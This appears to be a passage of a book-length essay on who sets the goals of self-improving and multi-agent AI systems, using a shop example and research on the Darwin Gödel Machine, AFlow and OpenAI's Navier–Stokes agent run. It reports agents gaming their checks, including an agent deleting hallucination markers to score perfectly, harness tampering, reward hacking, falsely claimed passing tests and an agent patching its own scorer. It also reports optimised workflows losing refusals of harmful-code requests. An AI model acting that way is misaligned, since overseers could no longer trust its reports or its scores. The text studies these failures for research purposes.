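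Only the tools change, while the model and the loop it runs in stay the same. The benchmark's tests score the finished repair but are not used to choose the tools. The goal is also less likely to be reworded than in a swarm, because the same agent reads the problem report and does the work.

A tool can still narrow the goal. An agent asked to stop double charges might write a script that lists every order with two payments less than a minute apart, then repair the code until the list is empty and report that it has finished. The script misses customers whose second charge comes an hour later. The agent has followed the script's narrower definition of a double charge, even though nobody changed the developer's instruction.

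### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest run of this general kind that a company has described is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which model how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a smooth flow can break down in this way, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

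Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reported that the agents worked largely autonomously. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also called them autonomous, but said OpenAI's mathematicians directed them. Quanta's description is closer to OpenAI's own account, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), in which people intervene repeatedly.

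OpenAI's staff chose the problems after hearing a rumour that two of the Millennium problems had been solved. They gave the official versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups of agents. Two ask for a proof that the flow always stays smooth, and two ask for a proof that it can break down. The groups therefore had opposite assignments, but all served the goal of settling the question.

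The staff also set some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. The staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems, moved agents to it from the others, and gave them the Euler result. They switched the agents to a newer version of the model during the run. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received this help.

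The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and message others in their own group. They sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, or about 31,000 an hour. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. The staff could direct the work based on its results, but nobody could have followed the hand-overs the way the developer did when she copied them herself.

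OpenAI's account doesn't explain how the agents within a group divided the work or whether one of them led the others. It also doesn't include the prompts, which OpenAI says it offered to show to Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians working on related problems. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calculated that the output for all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public prices of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model. The controversy in Axios' headline is over credit for the mathematics and the use of unpublished work, and doesn't affect who set the agents' goal.

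The table of seven parts looks quite different for these two systems:

| Part | Agent Swarm, for one request | The Navier–Stokes run |
|---|---|---|
| Stated objective | The user; the orchestrator fills the gaps | The Clay Institute wrote the problem; OpenAI's staff chose it |
| Task data | None for this request; Moonshot wrote the training tasks | No practice set disclosed; the staff supplied the Euler result |
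| Evaluator | None for this request; Moonshot's rules and judge models in training | The staff judged progress; a proof checker tested the final proof |
| Workflow | The orchestrator | The staff formed the groups; the division of work inside them is undisclosed |
| Rule for making changes | The orchestrator, as its training disposes it | The staff moved agents and shared ideas; otherwise undisclosed |
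| Rule for choosing what to build on | The orchestrator | Codex picked the ideas to share, at the staff's request; otherwise undisclosed |
| Stopping rule | The orchestrator, within preset step limits | Undisclosed |

In Agent Swarm, the decision about when to stop depends on the model's general judgment. Zhang's survey found no published method that explicitly trains an orchestrator to make that decision.

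OpenAI's staff clearly controlled the goal, even though they can't have known most of what the agents were doing. When they changed their minds about which problem mattered, thousands of agents switched to the new one, which is roughly what the control test requires. Mathematics also made the goal unusually easy to protect. GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours turning the proof into a form that Lean, a proof-checking program, could verify. If the agents had drifted toward an easier question, they would have proved the wrong statement, and a mathematician could have discovered that by reading the statement alone, a check that most requests don't allow.

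### How complaints became complaints filed

Suppose the owner of the online shop types "reduce customer complaints" into a system like Agent Swarm. She wants fewer customers to have a reason to complain. The orchestrator makes a plan and creates several subagents, one of which manages the shop's help page.

| Step | Text | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| The owner writes to the orchestrator | "Reduce customer complaints" | Not stated |
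| The orchestrator makes a plan | "Find the main causes of complaints and fix them. Track complaints per week." | Fewer causes, with the weekly count as a sign of progress |
| The orchestrator instructs the help-page subagent | "Reduce the number of complaints filed through the help page" | A lower count |
| The subagent reports back | "Done. Expect about 40% fewer complaints." | A lower count |

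The subagent has put the complaint form after three pages of advice and made customers log in to reach it, and both changes are consistent with its instructions.

The number of complaints is the number of customers with a problem multiplied by the share who complain. If 200 customers a week have a problem and half of them complain, the shop receives 100 complaints. Fixing the causes might leave 120 customers with a problem, and if half still complain, the count falls to 60. Hiding the form leaves all 200 with a problem, but if only 30% of them now complain, the count also falls to 60. The count given to the orchestrator falls by 40% in both cases.

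The goal changed when the orchestrator instructed the subagent. The owner's request was vague, but the plan was a correct interpretation of it and used the weekly count to check whether the repairs worked. The orchestrator then told the subagent to change the count itself and didn't mention the causes. The subagent couldn't notice the difference because it never saw the plan.

*Confucius Code Agent* (Wong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a summary that lost part of a task's purpose. When the coding agent's memory fills up, a second model summarises its work. One task was to make a program's login and network addresses work in test environments, partly by having its commands return errors instead of shutting the program down. A stronger model's summary kept the whole task. A weaker model's summary described the requirement as replacing the fatal errors, mentioned the test environments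 only in a remark about preferences, and left out the network addresses. An agent continuing from the weaker model's summary could complete everything on its list and still leave part of the task undone. Over 50 long tasks, the agent solved 26 with the stronger summariser and 22 with the weaker one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Asking before building

Wong and colleagues at Meta and Harvard also built a designer agent that checks its understanding with the user. A developer describes the agent she wants, for example one that sorts failed software tests. The designer agent then uses a form to ask which code the new agent may work on, what safety or speed limits apply, which tools it should have, and which tasks to test it on. It writes the prompts and connects the tools only after she confirms the specification. It then tests and revises the new agent until it meets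 its targets.

Wong and colleagues used this process to build their own coding agent. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it solved 52.7% of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, while Live-SWE-agent solved 45.8% with the same model. The two agents differ in too many ways to tell from this result whether the form helped.

On a form like this, the shop's owner would answer questions about what the agents may change and how to test their work. If one question was whether they may alter the complaint form, she would probably say no. If the only test proposed was "complaints filed per week", she might realise that the agents could pass it by hiding the complaint form, and add a second measure, such as the share of orders that arrive late or damaged. Or she might click "confirm", because a weekly count of complaints looks like a sensible measure.

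However, a confirmation step might not have caught the change. If the system had shown her the plan, she would have rightly approved it, because the plan was fine. The change came afterwards, when the orchestrator wrote the subagent's instructions. To catch it, the system would have to show her those instructions too, or copy the confirmed goal into every subagent's prompt so that the subagent could compare it with its assignment. Copying also works for 10,000 agents, whereas an owner can read the instructions of perhaps five or ten. She would do best to start with the agents that can change what her customers see.

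## Tracing what gives the changes their direction

An orchestrator that writes a workflow for one request takes its direction from the wording of the request and from its training. A system that tries many versions and scores them may also take direction from the scores. Suppose the designer agent rewrites the bug-fixing workflow for 30 rounds, and the group goes from repairing 20 of the 40 old bugs to repairing 29. The designer may have read each failure, found its cause and removed it. Or it may have made changes that hurt about as often as they helped, while the rule for choosing which version to build on kept the ones that happened to help. Nobody could tell which of these happened from the rising score alone.

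Knowing what determines the direction of the changes would help the developer decide what to check. If it is the designer's diagnoses, she should read them, because a misreading of "stop the double charges" could lead to the wrong changes to the workflow. If it is the evaluator, the diagnoses matter much less than what the forty tests reward.

A change can also help regardless of which failure prompted it. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite its own prompt after comparing its answers with an answer key. When they put wrong answers in the key, the new prompts did not score significantly worse on any of three sets of questions. They think the rewrites mostly added general advice, such as reasoning step by step, and rarely drew on any particular question. Choosing the best of several rewrites by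 a validation score didn't consistently help, though they ran few trials and could have missed an effect. If they are right, much of the changes' direction came from the model's training.

### One failure drawn at random

Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, devised a way to measure how far a failure directs the change that follows it. A parent agent has failed several tasks. A program draws one of these failures at random and shows it to the editor, meaning whatever agent or model writes the change. The edited child then attempts the parent's other failures as well as the one the editor saw. If reading the failure shaped the edit, the child should repair that failure more often than the rest. The difference is the edit's directedness:

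*d* = *Y*(*e*) − *Ȳ*(*F* \ {*e*})

Here *e* is the failure the editor saw and *F* is the set of all the parent's failures. *Y*(*e*) is 1 if the child repairs *e* and 0 if it doesn't, and the last term is the share of the other failures that the child repairs.

Suppose the current workflow fails on 11 of the 40 old bugs, and the designer agent sees one of them. If the next version repairs that bug and two of the other ten, *d* is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If it repairs only two of the other ten, *d* is −0.2. A single value means very little, so the measure averages *d* over many edits.

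The failure shown to the editor must be drawn at random, because a person might choose an easy one that almost any edit would repair. With a random draw, if the failure shown had no influence on the edit, then every failure in *F* was equally likely to be the one shown, and it should do no better than the average of the others. This comparison doesn't require estimating how hard each task is. Rong He took the idea from a 1943 experiment in which the biologists Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück asked whether bacteria become resistant to a virus in response to it, or whether resistant mutants arise regardless of exposure and then survive it.

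### The logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine already chooses most of the failures it targets at random, and its logs are public. Across six runs, Rong He found 145 changes in which the child worked and had attempted the target. The children repaired 12 of these targets, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. They repaired 8.3% of the targets and 11.6% of their parents' other failures, a difference of −3.3 points (95% confidence interval −8.2 to +2.0). In the main run on SWE-bench, the children repaired none of their 23 targets.

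This test could have missed a small effect, but probably not a large one. He calculated an 89% chance of detecting an advantage of eight points. He also checked whether the edits were aimed at something broader than the task, such as its programming language or the project it came from, and detected no effect.

The direction of the changes may depend little on the particular failures being diagnosed. Early in the main SWE-bench run, three different failures from two projects led to the same proposal, to let the editing tool change a few lines instead of rewriting the whole file. That is sensible advice for nearly any coding agent. The diagnosis prompt asks for a general improvement, and the agent that writes the code sees the proposal but not the failure behind it.

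On SWE-bench, the program sometimes replaces the failed task with a goal that the system's designers wrote, such as to stop submitting empty repairs. Edits given these goals raised the score by an average of 0.34 points, about the same as the 0.33 points from edits that followed the system's own diagnosis. The designers' goals may still have affected what changed. Every working child that had the empty-repair goal and attempted at least fifty tasks submitted fewer empty repairs than its parent, but many attempts produced no such child. Over all attempts, the goal's advantage could easily be due to chance.

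### What selection can do with aimless edits

Edits that gain a third of a point on average can still take an agent from 20% to 50% if something keeps the good ones and drops the bad ones, because the spread then matters more than the average. A typical edit in the main SWE-bench run repaired about seven of the 58 tasks and broke about six. The changes in score had a standard deviation of 7.2 points, but some of that was noise, because an agent doesn't score the same every time. Rong He estimated the noise at 3.3 points, which leaves a real spread of √(7.2² − 3.3²) ≈ 6.4 points.

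If the real effects of ten edits to the same parent follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 6.4 points, an edit picked at random gains nothing on average. The best of ten such draws lies, on average, 1.539 standard deviations above the mean, so the best edit should gain about 1.539 × 6.4 ≈ 9.8 points, even if the editor has no insight into any failure.

That figure assumes perfect scoring. A program that keeps the edit with the highest noisy score will see a gain of about 1.539 × 7.2 ≈ 11.1 points, of which only the fraction 6.4²/7.2² ≈ 0.79 is real. The same calculation for other numbers of edits gives:

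| Working edits to choose from | Gain of the truly best edit | Gain in the winner's noisy score | Real gain of that winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 13.4 | 10.6 |

Choosing from twenty edits instead of ten adds less than two real points. A second round of ten edits that starts from the winner adds far more, at least while there is still room to improve. This is what Neander meant by cumulative selection, and it works even if no edit is aimed at anything.

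Rong He simulated each SWE-bench run 2,000 times to see whether selection alone could explain the actual results. The simulated edits had zero average effect, and he took their spread, the noise and the share of working children from the logs. The median best score was 0.51 in the simulation, compared with 0.50 in the real run. It was 0.44 compared with 0.39 for the version with a fixed editor, and 0.24 compared with 0.23 for the version without an archive. Because he set the simulation's parameters from the same runs, the match shows only that selection was enough to produce the rise. Better diagnoses could also have contributed.

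The version without an archive is more direct evidence. Its agents diagnosed failures and edited themselves as in the full system, but no rule selected among the working child agents by score, and this version barely improved.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested a method that does not build on earlier versions at all. It asks a model for many separate programs and keeps the best. With the same $20 budget, this method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate evolutionary system, on four of nine mathematical problems. A variant that showed the model a few randomly chosen earlier programs that had run successfully did so on six. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports that choosing parents by score works better than choosing them at random. Both results can be true, because even the simplest method uses the score to choose the final program.

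Gideoni and colleagues also found that a problem's setup can limit what any search achieves. On one problem, where lower values are better, every method stopped at 0.3521. The researchers themselves then rewrote the part of the setup that defines and checks an answer, so that programs could search a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482.

In their work on agent workflows, those that automated searches had picked for their validation scores lost more than ten percentage points on new competition maths questions, and did worse than asking the model each question several times and taking the most common answer. The risk is that an evaluator with noisy tests, or only a few, such as forty old bugs, selects partly for luck.

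### Edits that did hit their target

Models may be able to use a diagnosis even though an analysis of one system's logs found no directedness. In a controlled experiment, Rong He had a small model, Qwen3-4B, revise the short page of instructions it followed when answering reasoning questions. Unlike the coding agents, it was given the failed question and the correct answer while it wrote. Its revisions corrected its answer to that question 51.9% of the time and its answers to the other failed questions 27.4% of the time.

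The revisions also lowered the model's overall score by 19 points on average, because they broke nearly a third of the answers that had been right. Many of those answers broke when a revision rewrote a line about answer length and format. An editor can correctly target one failure and still make the whole system worse, in which case a good evaluator would reject the edit.

In another version of the experiment, he planted bad rules in the instructions. One told the agent to write counts in words, although the answer key used digits. Twelve revisions followed failures caused by this rule, and none of them stopped the failures. In six, the editor wrongly diagnosed that the agent had not followed the rule, and two revisions stated the rule more firmly. The editor could see the key's answer but still treated the rule as correct. Its prompt had asked it to keep the format rules, and when he relaxed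 that request, one revision in eleven fixed the problem. So a rule that a person wrote can keep directing the edits even when it conflicts with the evaluator.

A second study kept the target failure fixed and varied which failure the editor was shown. Showing the editor the target instead of a similar failure raised the target's repair rate by 20 points for Qwen3-4B. For Phi-4-mini, another small model, the increase was about 7 points and not statistically significant.

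Self-editing has a different advantage in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where it produces working agents more often. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced a working agent when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the starting agent made every edit. On Polyglot, the figures were 75% and 23%. Zhang and colleagues had credited self-editing's success to improvements that build on one another, but Rong He found no sign that better agents wrote better edits. In the table above, the winner's real gain is 6.6 points when five of ten attempts work and 4.8 when three do. Self-editing therefore increases the evaluator's influence by giving it more working agents to choose from.

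The best evidence for diagnosis comes from a newer designer agent than the Darwin Gödel Machine's editors, which used models from 2024. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write the code around a model that classifies texts. Median accuracy was 34.6% when the designer could read the code and scores of its earlier designs, and 34.9% when it also had summaries of what had happened. When it could search the full records of what each design had done as files, the median was 50.0%. All three versions had the scores, so the extra 15 points came from seeing how designs failed. *Position* (2026) reports that in another system, removing the diagnosis step lowered results, and removing the check on new versions lowered them most.

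### When a good diagnosis scores zero

Directedness compares failures within one child, so it can't detect an edit that helps all of them equally. Suppose all 11 failures in the bug-fixing group occur because the workflow never starts the test database. The designer agent reads one failure, sees this and adds the missing step. The next version repairs all 11 bugs, so *d* is 1 − 1 = 0, which would count as no evidence of diagnosis even though the agent found the cause of every failure.

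Some systems look for this kind of edit. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a coding agent that receives records of several tasks and must find a shared pattern, then write a general improvement. Its edits show less directedness when they help with a wider range of tasks.

Rong He's own results include a milder case, from an agent that answers questions about a shop's orders by writing short programs. The agent's failures fell into families with common causes. Seeing another failure from the same family helped the editor repair the target failure as much as seeing the target itself, but a failure from a different family helped far less. Comparing against unrelated failures can therefore reveal a diagnosis that the main measure misses.

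The measure can fail in other ways too. The editor may fix the right cause, but the task may still fail for a second reason. The editor may also score well without understanding anything, as when one of the revised instruction pages contained the target's answer.

The developer can run the test if her program picks the failures at random and records, after each edit, whether the new version repaired the bug the designer saw, how many of the other failures it repaired, and how many working repairs it broke. With thirty rounds, she could detect only a large effect. The 24.5-point difference in the first controlled experiment was easy to detect with 27 revisions, but an eight-point difference would not be.

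### Keeping the instruction and changing the evaluator

A better way to find out what steers a whole run is to change something and see what follows. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. The same reasoning gives a test of the evaluator's influence on the run. The developer leaves the instruction "stop the double charges" as it is, changes what earns a high score, and runs the search again.

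For example, her original evaluator counts how many of the forty bugs the group repairs. The new one also deducts a point whenever a repair blocks a legitimate order. If the old evaluator leads to workflows that refuse every repeat order and the new one leads to workflows that ask the customer first, the direction comes from the evaluator. If both lead to the same workflow, it comes from her sentence, the starting workflow or the model's training. She needs several runs with each evaluator, because runs with the same evaluator will also differ.

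She should also compare the rejected candidates. If they differ between the two evaluators, the designer agent is responding to the scores it reads. If only the surviving candidates differ, the difference comes from selection.

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, ran a small experiment of this type. An agent had six attempts to edit a website so that more visitors would sign up, and simulated visitors responded to each version. The agent, its tools and its task stayed the same, and only the evaluator that accepted or rejected each edit changed:

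| What decided whether an edit stayed | Average sign-ups at the end (33.3 at the start) | Share of proposed edits that didn't help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim of improvement | 76.7 | 56% |
| A stronger model that read the edited site | 86.7 | 56% |
| The actual number of sign-ups | 113.0 | 56% |

The proposals were equally bad in all three versions, so the difference came from what the evaluator kept. Giving the agent only the verdict, without the sign-up numbers, led to nearly the same result (110.0). With three runs per evaluator, the exact ranking is uncertain.

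All three evaluators were meant to promote sign-ups, so the experiment mostly tested how well each could recognise an improvement. In one case, though, they differed on what counted as an improvement. The agent proposed no longer asking new users to confirm their email address. This scored well on the sign-up count, but the stronger model rejected it because it would inflate the number of unverified accounts. The agent's instruction was the same under both evaluators, so the choice of evaluator determined whether the site's verification policy would change.

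Optimising a model for an evaluator's approval can also lead it to act against an explicit instruction. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated audiences while instructing them to stay truthful. In the sales task, a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing.

In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) changed the evaluator in the middle of a run. Their system evolves its evaluators as well as its agents, and when a better evaluator replaces an old one, a program deletes the scores that depended on the old one. The ranking of agents in the archive changed and never returned to its earlier order. When the researchers kept the old scores, the ranking hardly moved. New scores will naturally change a ranking, but here the ranking also affects which agents have descendants. A developer who changes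 her tests halfway through a search and keeps the old results may therefore get a workflow still shaped by the tests she dropped.

### Does the person who writes the evaluator author the goal?

Suppose the developer runs these tests and finds that the evaluator determines the direction of the changes. She then controls the group's goal, rather than the people who wrote the evaluator's tests, because she chose those tests and can replace them. Her former colleagues wrote most of the shop's tests, and programmers on open-source projects wrote the tests in SWE-bench to keep their own software working. If one of them changed their mind today about what a good repair is, no agent would behave differently.

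One may still object that steering toward an outcome is different from intending it. A dog breeder who keeps the puppies with the flattest faces steers the breed toward breathing trouble as surely as if she wanted it, but she doesn't. Similarly, someone who decides to count sign-ups has steered the website toward unverified accounts, but it would be strange to call those accounts their goal.

The objection is right about intention, and it shows that controlling the direction of changes doesn't make every result your goal. But the objection is weaker once the person in control knows about the result. A breeder who has heard the puppies wheeze and keeps choosing flat faces can no longer say that the breathing trouble has nothing to do with her aims, because she has at least accepted it. Similarly, a developer has set what her evaluator rewards as a goal to the extent that she understands it,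 could change it and leaves it in place, and beyond that she has control without having set a goal.

The evaluator also chooses only among the workflows it receives. If every workflow that the designer agent proposes shows customers a pop-up warning, because the model's training favours pop-ups, choosing among them by test results can't remove the warning. Whoever chose the tests would have determined which differences between the workflows mattered, but the pop-up they all shared would have come from the model's training.

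It is harder to tell who sets the goal when the evaluator itself changes. In Iacob and colleagues' system, a new evaluator takes over only if it does better on a fixed set of examples, such as past decisions to accept or reject a paper, so the people who chose those examples still control the direction indirectly. When the researchers noticed that an evolved reviewer was too lenient on papers written by AI, they added a reward for rejecting such papers when an earlier reviewer had wrongly accepted them. This was a human decision about the goal, and anyone can find it in the code. The next reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates.

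The person who wrote the score can also lose control over the direction of the changes. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent that redesigns its own rules for selecting candidates. In one task, the official score gave some programs zero only because they broke a rule about imports, but the agent kept them as candidates based on its own measurements of their speed. This may well have served the purpose of the task better than the official score did, but the agent decided that on its own. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) examines the extreme case, in which agents choose which changes to keep without any task scores. The developer of such a system would have no evaluator to change, and would have to look for the standard of improvement in the agent's prompts and training.

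People who keep correcting an evaluator have the strongest claim to have set a goal through it. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* describes a project in which an agent spent 123 rounds improving a robot's skills. Over the same period, people made 113 repairs to the system around the agent, about twice the number of accepted changes to the skill library. Most of the repairs corrected what the agents were told, what they remembered or what they were rewarded for. The agents had diagnosed several of these faults themselves, in one case by declining a task and explaining why, but each time a person decided what the reward should have been.

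## Finding goals that no person wrote

In some systems, unlike in the robotics project, a program decides what to reward, and others end up pursuing a goal that nobody chose. Inventing goals may be part of the program's job. The program may also find a way to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure, or a change that helps with the task can alter behaviour that nobody was scoring.

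Goals that no person wrote show up in different places. A developer can read invented goals in the system's own task list, and she can detect a trick by comparing the score with another measure of the same thing. To notice a side effect, she has to test something that played no part in the search, and she may not think to test it until a customer notices the effect.

### A system that sets its own exercises

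In *AgentEvolver*, Zhai, Tao and colleagues (2025) describe a system from the Chinese company Alibaba that invents its own practice tasks and rewards. Unlike most of the systems discussed so far, it retrains the model inside the agent. It starts with an environment, such as a set of simulated apps, that comes with no tasks or rewards.

1. **Explore.** A model reads a short description of what the environment contains and what an agent can do there. It then tries things out, first broadly and then by following up whatever looked promising.
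2. **Write a task.** A model reads the record of this exploration and writes a request that the recorded actions would satisfy. The answer therefore exists before the question, so the system can set tasks that the agent couldn't yet solve.
3. **Filter.** A program discards near-duplicates and runs each recorded solution to check that it works.
4. **Judge the attempt.** The agent attempts the task, and a judge model compares its steps with the recorded solution. Attempts with irrelevant or repeated steps get zero unless there is a clear reason for them. Otherwise, correct attempts score high and incorrect ones low.
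5. **Divide the credit.** Another model reads the whole attempt and labels each step good or bad.

The reward for step *t* combines the two judgments:

*r*ₜ = α · *r*_step + (*r*_outcome, at the last step only)

The outcome and the step scores are first rescaled to a common range. Training then makes a step more or less likely according to the total reward from that step to the end. Suppose a three-step attempt succeeds, with a rescaled outcome of 1.0 and step scores of 0.5, −1.5 and 0.5. In their main test of this method, Zhai and colleagues weight the step scores by α = 0.1, which gives totals of 0.95, 0.90 and 1.05. The second step still becomes more likely, only a little less so than the other two, even though the model scored it badly, because most of each total comes from the outcome.

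The researchers compared the invented tasks with the benchmarks' own training tasks. These are average success rates on AppWorld and on a test of using tools over several turns:

| Practice tasks | Smaller model (7 billion parameters) | Larger model (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 29.8% |
| The benchmarks' own | 37.5% | 57.4% |
| Invented by the system | 36.1% | 52.3% |
| Both | 43.6% | 60.7% |

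On average, the invented tasks were nearly as useful as the benchmarks' own. For the smaller model, they led to better results on AppWorld (23.2% against 16.1%) but worse results on the other test (49.0% against 58.8%). With step-by-step credit and notes from past attempts, the system reached 45.2% on AppWorld and 57.6% on the other test without using any of the benchmarks' own tasks.

People still made many of the decisions. The researchers wrote the descriptions of the environments and specified how hard the tasks should be, including how many objects and operations each should involve. They also wrote the judge's principles, without which the judge model barely improved the agent, and chose the benchmarks used to test whether the method worked. Zhai and colleagues treat the invented tasks as stand-ins for an unknown set of tasks that users will want, so the invented tasks are subgoals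 by design.

If the shop's bug-fixing group worked this way, it might invent a useful exercise, such as a customer who pays in two browser tabs at once. It might also spend the night practising refunds. The developer would not have written either exercise, but she could read both in the log, and she would still control the goal as long as she judged the result on bugs she had chosen.

### A perfect score for removing the markers

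In the Darwin Gödel Machine's trial on hallucinations, people wrote both the objective and the score, and one agent scored well without meeting the objective. In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes hallucinated tool use, writing out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed, though it had run none.

To catch this, Zhang and colleagues had the agent's code insert special markers whenever it really used a tool. A marker in the model's own text meant that the model was imitating a tool call. An agent earned up to 1 point on a task for a log without such imitations, and up to 2 if it also used tools in all its calls to the model. The final score was the average over three SWE-bench tasks, which Zhang and colleagues thought were enough because a model that hallucinates on one task is likely to do so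 on others. The run lasted 150 rounds.

Agent 96 scored 1.67 out of 2.0. Its ancestors had improved the record of tool use, then tried several remedies, such as deleting an imitated tool call from the text when the code found no real one. Agent 114 reached a perfect score after two modifications. The edit that produced it replaced the code that wrote the markers with a tidier record format. Without the markers, the check could no longer detect hallucinations, although the model could hallucinate as freely as before. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it was meant to measure.

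The distinction between the two agents is less clear than it looks from their scores. Deleting an imitated tool call also hides a symptom, since the model still produced the call. But later steps can no longer rely on the false result, which is at least part of what the researchers wanted.

The trick happened even though the agents had instructions not to change the markers and couldn't see the checking code while they edited themselves. Hiding the check did help. Objective hacking occurred more often when the agents could see it, though Zhang and colleagues give no rates. That difference suggests that the models made some use of what they knew about the check, but it doesn't show whether agent 114's edit was planned. The comment in its code mentions only a structured format replacing text markers, which is how a programmer might describe ordinary tidying. If such an edit turned up by accident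 once in 150 rounds, it would score just as well as a planned one.

In the shop's case, this would be a test that detects double charges by counting entries in the payment log. A repair that records both charges as one entry would pass the test, but the customer would still pay twice. The developer could discover this by comparing the log with the bank's records, which no agent can edit.

### How often do edits corrupt the measurement?

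One striking agent from one run is little evidence of how often such agents appear. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) had a language model search the published records of several systems for edits that broke a condition of honest measurement. Such an edit might leave a stored score that no longer matches the real one, or a set of tests with some missing. The ADAS entry in their table refers to the project behind Meta Agent Search.

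| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings still present in the final best agent (average) |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Unknown |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

In the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, some faults from the first ten rounds were still there at the end of runs that lasted 80 to 100 rounds.

These figures can include accidents as well as cheating, because the definition deliberately ignores what the model intended and whether the edit helped it. A careless bug that loses half a log counts as tampering. The auditing model also makes mistakes. It found 74.9% of the bad edits that the researchers had planted and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a round with ten harmless ordinary edits would have a 1 − 0.937¹⁰ ≈ 48% chance of at least one false alarm, though the true chance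 is probably lower because the planted harmless edits closely resembled the bad ones. The ranking of the systems still seems more trustworthy than the percentages. AFlow's agents could edit only prompts and the order of steps, and AFlow has by far the fewest findings.

Self-improvement doesn't always make this problem worse. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a system built by their company, Weco AI, in which one agent rewrites another's code over 100 versions. The agent being rewritten sees one set of scores while it works, and a program uses a second set, which that agent never sees, to select the version to keep.

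Srikanth and colleagues then tested several versions on a kind of task that wasn't used in the search, writing fast code for graphics chips. Each agent saw only how fast its code ran in isolation. The researchers put the code into a real training program and measured how much of the speed remained. By this standard, the starting agent hacked its reward in 55% of 38 cases and the final agent in 32%. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years did so in 39%. Nobody had selected for less reward hacking, and the researchers can't tell which edits reduced it, but the final agent's prompts include a reminder that a hidden test will score its work.

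The same run included a broken scoring script, which crashed on every test case if one case failed. The final agent patched it so that one failure no longer affected the others. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the evaluation and did not exploit it. However, the repair would presumably also have raised its score, so an agent could have made the same edit out of honesty or self-interest. A developer would also normally want to know before an agent patches its own scorer.

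### Refusals lost to a better workflow

A side effect is harder to find, because the score can rise for legitimate reasons. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) used AFlow, the tree search over workflows, to improve the programming of an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The search started from a single-step workflow and ran for 20 rounds on practice problems from HumanEval, none of which calls for a refusal.

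The original and optimised workflows then received a separate set of requests to write harmful software. The original workflow refused 36.3% of them and the optimised one 5.6%. The agent produced working harmful code for 54.4% of the requests with the original workflow and 83.1% with the optimised one.

The new workflow looked harmless. It generated three answers independently and had an ensemble step choose the best. Shao and colleagues think this step caused most of the damage, because it preferred the more detailed answer. In one case it chose a program that really contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed what the attack would do.

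Simple arithmetic supports this explanation. Suppose each of the three attempts refuses 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the ensemble step takes any answer over a refusal. The workflow then refuses only when all three attempts do, which happens about 4.8% of the time (0.363³), close to the measured 5.6%. The attempts are not independent, since some requests are more blatant than others, so the agreement may be partly luck. But the calculation shows that three attempts and an ensemble step that favors detailed answers could produce the drop in refusals even if the model were no more willing to help attackers.

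If so, a person who wrote the same ensemble by hand would have lost the refusals too. Shao and colleagues didn't run that comparison, and they report on only one optimised workflow. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) offers related evidence from models that handle images as well as text. Giving these models tools, without any workflow search, raised the rate at which they failed to refuse harmful requests on every model and benchmark in the main experiments, by 5.7 percentage points on average. Models seem to easily lose safe behaviour they learned in plain conversation when a person or a program builds a system around them.

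Adding a safety reminder to the ensemble step brought the refusal rate back up to only 13.1%. The developer would do better to include some requests that the agent should refuse in the tasks used to select the workflow.

Systems that set their own exercises can have the same trouble. Shao and colleagues also tested Absolute Zero, in which one model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. Its responses to harmful requests became steadily less safe over 200 training steps, even though the practice material contained nothing explicitly harmful. A further round of safety training raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

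### The refund habit

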